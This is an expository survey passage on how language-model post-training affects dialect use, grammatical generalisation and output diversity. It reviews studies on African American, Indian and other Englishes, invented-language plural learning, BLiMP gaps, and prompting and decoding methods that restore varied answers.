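In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three tuned models to write tweets in African American English, 250 at a time. They compared the output with about 110,000 real tweets whose authors probably used the dialect. The table shows how often five features appeared per 10,000 sentences.

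| Feature | Example | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | She be late | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| No "is" or "are" | They late | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| "Done" for completed actions | I done told you | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |
| "Ain't" | I ain't going | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Multiple negatives | I don't know nothing | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |

Gemma used every feature less often than people did or about as often, so general suppression of nonstandard grammar could explain its results, but not Llama's. Llama used habitual "be" a tenth as often as people, but "ain't" more than three times as often and "done" almost five times as often. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, used "be" twice as often as people and "done" a quarter as often. Llama's heavy use of "ain't" resembles over-regularisation within the dialect, with one well-known marker used in place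 of a wider range of grammar.

Some of the excess may come from the request. A person told to write 250 tweets in a named dialect would probably exaggerate the dialect too, whereas the people in the comparison were tweeting without such an instruction.

Dunlap and McCoy also checked which subjects went with each feature. GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" after "people" and "they" more than humans did, but never after "he" or "she". Dunlap and McCoy describe mismatches like this as misuse, but topic could partly explain them. GPT-4o mini never used "she" with any of the four features they checked, so it may have written few sentences about women. Their method identifies the subject but not the meaning, so it would count "He be working right now" and "He be working Sundays" alike. Speakers of the dialect would have to read the sentences to find misuse like the first example.

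In a second task, the models played an African American man or woman from a given city in an interview. The prompt asked for natural conversation but didn't mention a dialect. All three models used habitual "be" and multiple negatives less often than the speakers in 272 real interviews. This may show only that the models didn't treat the role as a request for dialect. The generated interviews also resembled one another, with many repeated phrases and stock accounts of absent fathers and dangerous streets.

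### Dialect before and after post-training

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for the cause of such problems by testing base models, tuned models and reward models on matched texts in standard American and African American English. Tokenisation was one possible cause, since tweets in African American English needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than standard versions of the same tweets. To test this, Yang gave nine tuned models reasoning problems split into single characters. The accuracy gap between the two dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way the tokeniser splits a prompt doesn't explain the gap.

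Nine base models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, were already worse at predicting the African American English versions of the problems. Their loss was about 0.56 higher per token, so they gave the actual next token only about 57% as much probability on average. This difference can't come from post-training. But even a base model that had learned the dialect perfectly would have a higher loss on these versions, because hardly anyone writes maths or programming problems in the dialect. Only a recognition test in the dialect would show whether the models have learned its grammar.

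Yang also compared gradients, the directions in which training on a text would change a model's parameters. The similarity between the gradients for versions of the same problem in different dialects was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15% of the characters in a standard problem had about the same effect as changing the dialect. Yang concludes that dialect is harder for the models to learn from, though the result may reflect how much a gradient depends on style. Either way, when two gradients point in different directions, training on one text does little to improve predictions of the other, so a dialect probably needs its own training text.

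Yang tested ten reward models by having each score the same correct answer after a question in standard English and after the same question in African American English. The answer scored 0.43 higher after the standard English question on algorithm problems, but 0.08 lower on logic and 0.14 lower on planning. These differences are weak evidence on whether training suppresses dialect, because the dialect was in the user's question and not in the answer. Reinforcement learning compares a model's answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so lowering the reward by the same amount for every answer to a prompt leaves the KL-penalised optimum unchanged.

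When Yang had the reward models score isolated words as answers, words found only in the dialect texts scored higher than words found only in the standard texts. A single word is a poor substitute for an answer, so this test leaves the question of suppression open. Yang ran no training experiments and acknowledges that the results can't show at which stage the disparities arise.

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) cite more direct evidence from Mire and colleagues (2025) that reward models steer output toward White Mainstream English. Their own study, *DiaLLM*, starts from the observation that models understand many varieties of English but answer in a standard, American-leaning one, and it follows dialect through several stages of training. They continued pretraining Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, then tuned them for Australian, Indian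 or Northern British English.

At each stage, the models answered 25 casual questions, such as what to eat on a lazy Sunday morning, and a program counted dialect words, spellings and grammatical features in the answers. The original models, the ordinary instruction-tuned versions and even the models given the extra pretraining used almost no markers of Indian English, such as "I am understanding". Use of these markers rose sharply only after fine-tuning on answers in Indian English.

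In this comparison, post-training had almost nothing to remove. But the questions gave no hint that an Indian speaker should answer, so even a base model with an excellent command of Indian English would rarely have used it. The result resembles the default rates in the invented family B, but the comparison lacks the rates on request that would help show whether the models were missing the ability. The comparison is also incomplete for Gemma, because Painter and colleagues started from its instruction-tuned version after the base version did poorly in early tests.

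Two judges per variety compared a Llama model fine-tuned on dialect answers with the ordinary tuned version. Excluding ties, they found the fine-tuned model more dialectal in 84% of Indian and 87% of Northern British comparisons, but only 48% of Australian ones. The paper also reports that the Indian English judges agreed on only 28% of the 25 pairs, which is incompatible with the 84%. A share of 84% implies 36 votes for the fine-tuned model, so both judges must have chosen it for at least 11 pairs, or 44%.

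Some of the fine-tuned output misused grammar. One answer in the Indian English style contains "it's not appropriate to judge or are criticizing them", which would be odd in any variety of English. An automatic system made the training examples by converting standard answers into dialect, so the model may have learned this mistake during post-training.

Painter and colleagues also tried rewarding dialect features. By the program's separate count, Qwen produced 0.87 markers per 1,000 tokens after training with GRPO, the algorithm that raised this reward the most, compared with 2.34 after fine-tuning alone. Raters also ranked the GRPO answers as the least dialectal among those from the three preference-tuning methods, so a model can evidently score well on a detector of dialect grammar without sounding like a speaker of the dialect.

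### Which country is the user from?

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition more directly by creating parallel conversations in nine national varieties of English and having 17 tuned models identify the variety or choose a matching reply. The best models were correct about 70% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among nine countries.

Canadian English was especially difficult. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, identified it correctly 33% of the time and labelled it American 31% of the time, while Qwen3-235B was right 15% of the time and answered "American" 69% of the time. Canadians write "colour" like the British but "organize" like Americans, so identifying their English requires combining cues. Suppression of dialect in a model's own writing wouldn't directly explain these recognition failures. They could reflect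 difficulty with the task more than missing knowledge, since Hu and Levy found that prompted questions understate models' knowledge of grammar.

Further training on the same kind of data raised Qwen3-8B's score on short conversations from about 30% to about 90%. Some of that gain may be specific to artificial conversations, since the model improved less on real text from six countries, from 38.9% to 58.3%.

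While making the conversations, Oh and colleagues also found that models easily replaced standard vocabulary and spelling on request but tended to keep standard grammar even when told not to. They got better results by giving the models one grammatical rule at a time. The models could therefore still produce the nonstandard forms but underused them, and a more careful prompt can partly correct this.

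Other mistakes came from using British forms where they weren't needed. Models changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who accept "eggplant", and "organize" to "organise" for Canadians. They also used British spellings for Philippine English, which follows American spelling. A model that had reverted to standard American English would have got all three right. The instruction to convert the text may have encouraged unnecessary changes, but a model with accurate information about these varieties should have left these words alone.

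Oh and colleagues also asked linguists who were native speakers which grammatical features an AI system should use in its replies. The linguists rejected up to 90% of the features in a standard atlas of English varieties, depending on the dialect. Other native speakers then compared replies that used only the approved features with replies that used every feature a user might use. Averaged over six varieties, they preferred the replies with only approved features 81% of the time and the others 4% of the time.

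Low rates of dialect grammar in a model's ordinary answers are weak evidence of harmful over-regularisation. It would be fairer to compare those answers with how speakers of the dialect write when they answer a stranger's question. A novelist who asks for a Nigerian or Irish character needs a fuller range of the dialect's grammar, so misusing that grammar or failing to follow the request matters most in such cases.

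### Learning a plural that has exceptions

It is hard to know how many examples of a real dialect a model has seen, but with an invented language the experimenter supplies all of them. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave GPT-4o and o3-mini a task that Kathryn Schuler and colleagues had designed for children and adults. The task uses nine invented nouns, some of which take the regular plural ending "-ka", while each of the others has its own ending. One version has five regular nouns and four exceptions, and the other has three regular nouns and six exceptions.

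The numbers come from the Tolerance Principle, a proposed limit on how many exceptions a rule can have before children stop treating it as general. As *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) sets it out, a rule that could apply to N words tolerates at most

$$\theta_N = \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

exceptions. For nine nouns the limit is 4.1, so children should extend "-ka" to new nouns when there are four exceptions but not when there are six.

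The regular nouns were also the most common. Even with six exceptions, 59% of the plurals that learners encountered ended in "-ka". After the learning phase, they had to form plurals of six new nouns. The table shows how often they used "-ka".

| | Four exceptions | Six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "-ka" among plurals in the input | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
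| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |

The children followed the predicted rule closely. When there were six exceptions, they mostly avoided "-ka", even though it was the majority ending in what they had heard, so they weren't just copying the most frequent form. Adults and o3-mini came closer to the input rates. GPT-4o responded to the number of exceptions, as the children did, but in both versions it used "-ka" much less than they did.

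Ma and Xu describe o3-mini's behaviour as probability matching like that of adults. The averages support this, but the individual runs don't, because some used "-ka" for every new noun and others rarely or never did. The adults split in a similar way. GPT-4o's scores don't show which endings it used instead of "-ka", so its low rates could reflect a mixture of the other endings or a preference for one.

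Ma and Xu ran each model 15 times in each condition, but used only three orderings of the learning material. They set GPT-4o's temperature to 0, so its repeated runs on the same ordering were probably nearly identical. The results are therefore less certain than they would be with 15 independent learners.

Afterwards, Ma and Xu asked the models how they had chosen the endings. GPT-4o never identified "-ka" as the regular ending, while o3-mini did so in 10 of 15 runs when the language had four exceptions and in 7 of 15 when it had six. GPT-4o's rates were therefore probably low because it failed to find the pattern. Suppression is an unlikely cause, since no rater had a reason to dislike an invented plural.

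In a second experiment, the models read 24 sentences in another invented language and then judged whether new ones were correct. O3-mini rejected almost all the new sentences, including the correct ones, and in many runs its explanation was that it had accepted only sentences matching the examples. Yet it could fix nearly all of the incorrect sentences when asked. It had applied a very strict standard of correctness, so its judgments alone would have looked like a failure to learn.

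Both models in these experiments were tuned, and they differ in far more than their reasoning training. Without results from their base models, we cannot tell whether post-training made GPT-4o worse at extending "-ka" or made o3-mini better. The task would suit a base model because the learning material consists of short stories about people buying and sharing the invented objects. A researcher could end the text just before a new plural and measure the probability of each ending. Repeating this at every training stage of an open model family such as Olmo 3 would show where the behaviour changes.

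### Invented words in real languages

Other researchers invent only the words and test whether a model can apply the grammar of a real language to them. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) did this in English, German, Tamil and Turkish in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*. People don't always agree on how to inflect a new word. They gave "veeded", "ved" and "vode" as past tenses of the invented verb "veed", for example, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the most popular human ones. The 2023 version of ChatGPT still did worse than people and worse than older systems built for the task. It also tended to produce real words instead of inflecting the invented ones, especially in languages where it had more training data.

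Later models did much better. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. Apart from BERT, an older model that isn't a chatbot, the models were about as accurate as people overall. The models did worst in Catalan. In Spanish, four of them got every plural right, while people got 95.7% right.

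Pantelidou and colleagues found that a language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than a measure of grammatical complexity. They take this as evidence that the amount of training data matters more than the grammar. Four languages are too few to establish this, and the number of speakers is only a rough stand-in for the amount of text, since Catalan has an unusually strong presence online for its size. Some of the Catalan errors also involved spelling more than grammar. For example, both people and models wrote "fronjes" as the plural of "fronja", where Catalan spelling requires "fronges".

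In English, people scored 84.8%, significantly below the models, partly because of typing errors and answers such as "more". The test also accepted only the regular plural, so someone who gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", by analogy with "cacti", received no credit. A model that always chose "sunguses" would get full marks despite removing a kind of variation that people show. Weissweiler and colleagues' scoring handles this better, although a model could still satisfy it by giving the most popular answer every time.

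### Rare constructions in the training data

Changing a base model's training data gives better evidence about where real gaps come from. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* describes an experiment on the nine BLiMP tests where a small model did worst. One tests where "ever" can appear. English allows "Only the guests Ann invited have ever complained" but not "The guests only Ann invited have ever complained", because "only" has to apply to the whole subject.

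The model had 124 million parameters and learned from 100 million tokens of web text. For each of the nine tests, the researchers trained a new copy after replacing 1% of that text with artificial documents, which contained only about 3,000 examples of the relevant construction. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine tests. On the one about "only" and "ever", it rose from 20.9% to 69.4%. Adding the same amount of unrelated artificial text didn't help.

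This is strong evidence that the lack of examples caused some of the gaps, but most did not fully close. Two of the eight scores that improved were still below the 50% expected from guessing, and another two were only just above it. The unrelated text alone changed one score by 11 points, so some of the smaller gains, of about 12 or 13 points, may be largely due to chance. The artificial examples also used the same sentence patterns as the test, so the model may have learned those patterns instead of a general rule.

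The best result was in distinguishing grammatical sentences like "It's herself that Maria blames" from ungrammatical ones like "It's herself that blames Maria". The small model's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, while Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%. About 30 examples were enough to bring the small model to 72.3%. Training on a huge collection of web text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns this distinction, even though a few well-chosen sentences can teach it.

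Dialect grammar could have gaps of the same kind, because it is also rare in web text. Indian English markers stayed near zero after Painter and colleagues gave models extra pretraining on 20 million tokens from 18 varieties. This seems to count against such a simple remedy, but they counted markers in answers to ordinary questions, whereas BLiMP compares the probabilities of two sentences. The models may have learned to recognise Indian English grammar from the new text, even if ordinary questions did not prompt them to use it. A recognition test in Indian English, before and after the extra pretraining, would show whether they had.

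## Whether the missing variety can be brought back

If post-training has only narrowed a model's defaults, changing how it is sampled or how the request is worded should make its answers varied again. Success without retraining would show that the tuned model had kept the alternatives. The evidence is weaker when a method changes the weights or brings in the base model, since either could be the source of the variety.

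### Why a higher temperature barely helps

Raising the sampling temperature makes the probabilities more even for every next-word choice in a text, including choices with only one right answer. Suppose a tuned model chooses between two acceptable words at odds of 99 to 1. At a temperature of T, the odds become 99^(1/T) to 1. Elsewhere in the text, a single correct word has a probability of 99%, and 1,000 wrong words share the remaining 1% equally. The table shows the effect on both choices.

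| Temperature | Rarer of the two acceptable words | Any of the 1,000 wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 76% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the rarer acceptable word still has a probability below 5%, but the model makes a mistake at the other point about a third of the time. Mistakes become this common because there are a thousand wrong words, and each starts out so unlikely that raising the temperature multiplies its probability many times over.

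Developers can limit the damage from high temperatures by excluding unlikely tokens before sampling. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B at temperatures of 3 and 5, allowing only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. They measured variety with the Vendi score, counting only answers at least 95% as good as the model's average ordinary answer. On chat prompts, the best setting raised the score from 2.4 to 3.5. On stories, the score fell from 5.3 at every setting, to 3.1 at best and almost zero at the most extreme.

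Some preferences in tuned models are also far stronger than 99 to 1. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the odds between the two most likely tokens were more than a million to one. Turning such odds into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the model's interface accepts at most 2.

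### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the request rather than the temperature. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to whatever the user asked for. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that response is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes it is a list, which has room for less common ones.

The user asks for five responses to a task, each with a numerical probability, and tells the model to sample them from the full distribution. To get more unusual answers, the user can instead ask only for responses with a probability below, say, 10%. The model writes all five in one reply, so the earlier ones are in its context when it writes the later ones. The user keeps the whole list or picks one response, at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. Six such calls give 30 answers. The model writes the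 stated probabilities as text, and they can differ greatly from the probabilities it samples from.

The method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. Diversity was measured by embedding distance and averaged over models current in 2025, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones from the same developers.

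The best evidence that tuned models keep their alternatives comes from poems by Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with published versions from each training stage. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, or 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the version after DPO retained 66.8% of the base model's score. Changing the request therefore closed more than half of the gap without altering the weights. This result covers one model and one task. It also compares only amounts of diversity, so the recovered poems may differ from those the base model would have written. Full recovery may not be desirable if some of the base model's variety came from bad poems.

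The result for US states concerns a different model and a different quantity. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name states and give each a probability, averaged the probabilities over ten trials, and compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence was 0.12, roughly that between a 60/40 split and an 81/19 split, so the match was good but not exact.

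They also counted the answers models gave to 40 questions of this type. Verbalized sampling came closer to the RedPajama frequencies than the other prompts did, and nearly all the answers were still correct. But they collected the answers in lists of 20. A model that avoids repeating itself can name California only once per list, which limits California to 5% of the answers however often people write about it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking for a list.

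Human ratings give an idea of how much the list contributes. Raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities made more of a difference.

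Later comparisons are less favourable to asking for probabilities. Geng and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that asking for a plain list often produced more variety than verbalized sampling once they had tuned the list's length. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many correct answers. In 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked for all of them, and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% and 89%, respectively.

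Verbalized sampling can also reduce quality, although Zhang and colleagues found little loss overall. In *Creative Priming* (2026), the average score a judge gave GPT-5.4's answers fell from 89.7 with direct requests to 85.2 with verbalized sampling. GPT-5-nano's score fell further, from 90.6 to 83.2.

### Describing a population and answering as its members

A model can be much more accurate when it describes how a group would answer than when it plays the group's members one at a time. Jang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with 100 questions from Pew surveys. They gave it 100 personas, described by features such as age, education and party, and collected one answer from each. When they repeated a sample of these calls 50 times, 57% of the persona-question pairs gave the same answer every time.

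Jang and colleagues compared the personas' answers with the real survey by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The distance was 0.46. It was 0.22 when the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to state the whole distribution in one reply. The second result is better evidence of retained knowledge than their A-and-B tasks, where the model only had to repeat percentages given in the prompt. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency across nine tasks on human behaviour, with some exceptions.

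Raising the temperature does little to bring a model's choices closer to the probabilities it states. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B choose one flight destination at a time and separately state how likely each destination was. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.61 at a temperature of 1.

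Simulating individual people requires separate answers rather than a single description. To get them, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance from the survey to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had no effect.

### Random strings and dice

Another way to get varied answers is to give the model a source of randomness. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string first and then work out its answer from it. Suppose the task is to flip a coin that lands on heads 30% of the time. The model might write "k7Q", add up the characters' ASCII codes (107, 55 and 81) to get 243, and keep the last digit, 3. If the digits 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, the answer is tails.

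The characters don't have to be perfectly random. Suppose each character's code is odd 70% of the time, independently of the others. A simulated coin flip based on one character would be badly skewed, but the sum of five codes is odd 50.5% of the time. Each further character reduces the bias. Misaki and Akiba prove a general result of this kind.

They tested the method on five models, with ten runs of 100 answers for each task. With the string, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was about as accurate on the 30/70 coin as a real random number generator. The method also helped with open-ended requests, such as stories and names. In sets of eight answers, R1 averaged 6.2 distinct ones with the string, compared with 4.7 when told to be diverse and 5.6 when also run at a higher temperature. The string and the higher temperature got similar usefulness scores. Models with fewer than about 8 billion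 parameters may fail at the arithmetic, and one larger model sometimes used only the first character of the string, which brought the bias back.

Geng and colleagues use a random number generator to make the random choices for the model. In their method, Gacha decoding, the model first lists the decisions that a task involves, such as a story's setting and narrator. For each decision, it lists several options and the generator picks one. The model sees each pick before it lists options for the next decision, so if the setting is ancient Rome, the options for the narrator might include a gladiator and a senator. When Claude Opus 4.8 picked from its own lists instead, it favoured options near the middle, and the quality-filtered Vendi score on chat prompts fell from 10.6 to 5.3.

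The full method made Opus 4.8's answers 7.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, with 256 answers per chat prompt. It also worked well on several open models when they always chose the most likely next token. In the Qwen 3.5 family, models that followed instructions better produced more variety with this method, although their direct answers to chat prompts were less varied. A tuned model can therefore list many good options even when it nearly always chooses the same one.

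### The effect of the chat template

Peeperkorn and colleagues found that tuned models typically wrote less varied stories when the request was in the chat template than when it was plain text. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, made the same comparison with five tuned models on a wider range of tasks. Plain text produced more diversity in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. For one set of short stories, the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's answers rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. In another test, requests for a random news story produced mostly science headlines with the template, but also headlines about sport, health and politics without it.

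Plain-text labels for the user and assistant also reduced diversity, so the special markers aren't the only cause. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. Adding an instruction to be creative hardly changed diversity on one set of story prompts, where plain text increased it considerably. The instruction produced more diversity than plain text for travel recommendations, but it reduced diversity for book recommendations.

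The tuned models had therefore kept some of the variety that the template suppressed. It is less certain how much of that variety is useful, because the diversity scores included poor answers. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and then removed the template at test time. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 39% to 24%, but accuracy on short Python problems rose from 16% to 30%. For general requests, a reward model scored the answers written with the template higher.

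A developer might avoid this trade-off by fine-tuning without the template. A model that Yun and colleagues trained this way solved 44% of the maths problems. They report that its outputs were about as diverse as those of the model whose template they had removed. That holds for explanatory questions, but on short stories its gain in diversity was less than a third as large as the other model's.

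### Borrowing from the base model

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* describes a method in which a base model and its tuned version write each answer together, with a rule choosing which model supplies the next token. In one version, the base model supplies it when the probability of its most likely token is below a chosen threshold, a sign that the text could reasonably continue in several ways. The tuned model supplies function words such as "and" and "if", and everything else where the base model is more certain. Raising the threshold lets the base model write more of the text, which increases variety.

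The best rule improved a joint measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative that needed no retraining, and human ratings also favoured it. The tests covered instructions, dialogue and stories, and used paired base and tuned versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method is useful to anyone who has the weights of both models, but it reveals little about what the tuned model can do alone, because if the base model supplies the unexpected word at each turning point of a story, the variety comes from what the base model learned.

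The same limit applies to *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), which puts some of the base model's layers back into the tuned model. In three model families, this gave more diversity than the other methods on questions with many right answers, with few errors. The advantage remained when every method used verbalized sampling.

Jang and colleagues used a similar operation to study the cause of the narrowing. They scaled the weight change from post-training, added it to a base model and measured how far the model's choices were from the percentages in the prompt. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. This links the narrowing to the direction in which post-training moved the weights, though it can't separate the effects of the different stages of post-training.

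### Amplifying weights in the tuned model

*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a tuned model's weights without needing the base model. It runs the tuned model on contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal reaching it. It then increases, by a fixed proportion, the weights that rank near the top for the creative instructions but not for the others.

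Schapiro and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a task that asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. Each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and words such as "galaxy" and "xylophone" recurred across model families. The method reduced that share by 10.2 percentage points. The improvement would probably be smaller on a new task, because they chose the best settings for each model on this one.

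They then used those settings on two other tasks, inventing uses for everyday objects and designing game-show challenges, and had 720 people rate the answers. The raters found the answers more original on both tasks, and found the new uses more surprising but less useful. Similarity between answers from the same model fell by only 2.4% for uses and 5.5% for challenges. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 3 points.

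The method adds no new text and no weights from another model, so the tuned models must already have contained what they needed to give the more unusual answers. But Schapiro and colleagues didn't test the base models, so the results can't show whether the method restored variety that post-training had suppressed or pushed the models toward answers that their base versions would seldom have given.

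### Why Olmo 3 seemed beyond recovery

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the collapse at inference time alone, without further training. Their experiment was narrower than this conclusion, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the results from verbalized sampling. They switched off the reasoning in Olmo 3's Think models and sampled new answers to the same prompts at the same temperature. They didn't ask for several answers in one reply or give the models a source of randomness.

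The Tulu 3 poems show how a loss of diversity can be in the weights and still be partly reversible by changing the request. After DPO, the model's poems had less than a quarter of the base model's diversity when it was asked directly, but two thirds when the request was different. The weights determine a model's response to every prompt, so training can narrow its responses to "write a poem" much more than its responses to "write five poems".

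Olmo 3's Think models may be harder to diversify than Tulu 3, because their SFT examples came from only two teacher models. Running verbalized sampling on each stage of Olmo 3 would test this.

### Human rates and failed requests

A model that gives varied answers on request may not give each one as often as people do. Gacha decoding gives every listed option the same chance, so it would turn a 70/30 choice between two variants into 50/50. GPT-4o's descriptions of the Pew surveys were much more accurate than its simulated answers, but more than a fifth of the answers in those descriptions would still have had to change to match the real ones. The string method can follow a stated rate, but the user or the model has to know the right rate first.

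Grammar is a further difficulty, and none of these studies counted grammatical variants. A page of prose can contain many places where "that" is optional, and one random draw at the start doesn't determine all of them. A model told to leave out "that" might do so in nearly every sentence, which would only replace one uniform pattern with another.

Asking a model for a particular kind of speaker can also produce caricature. When Dunlap and McCoy asked Llama for African American English, it overused "ain't". Less obvious mismatches can remain even when the overall results look realistic. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a charity. With verbalized sampling, the donations became closer to those of real participants, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model they had fine-tuned on the real conversations. But the simulated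 participants still wrote more complex sentences than people did.

A failed request is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Jang and colleagues tried seven changes to the prompt to make GPT-4o choose its answers at the stated rates, including examples and a step-by-step sampling procedure, but none came close. They argue that the sampling procedure can't work because the model's random numbers are skewed. When they asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

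Yet Misaki and Akiba's string method cut GPT-4o's divergence from the 30/70 coin by 92%. Without the string, the model had given the same answer every time. Anyone who stopped after the first seven attempts would have wrongly concluded that no prompt could make GPT-4o vary its answers in roughly the right proportions. Even when every prompt fails, the ability may be easy to restore. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided models could take either side again after a little training in recognising the two viewpoints.
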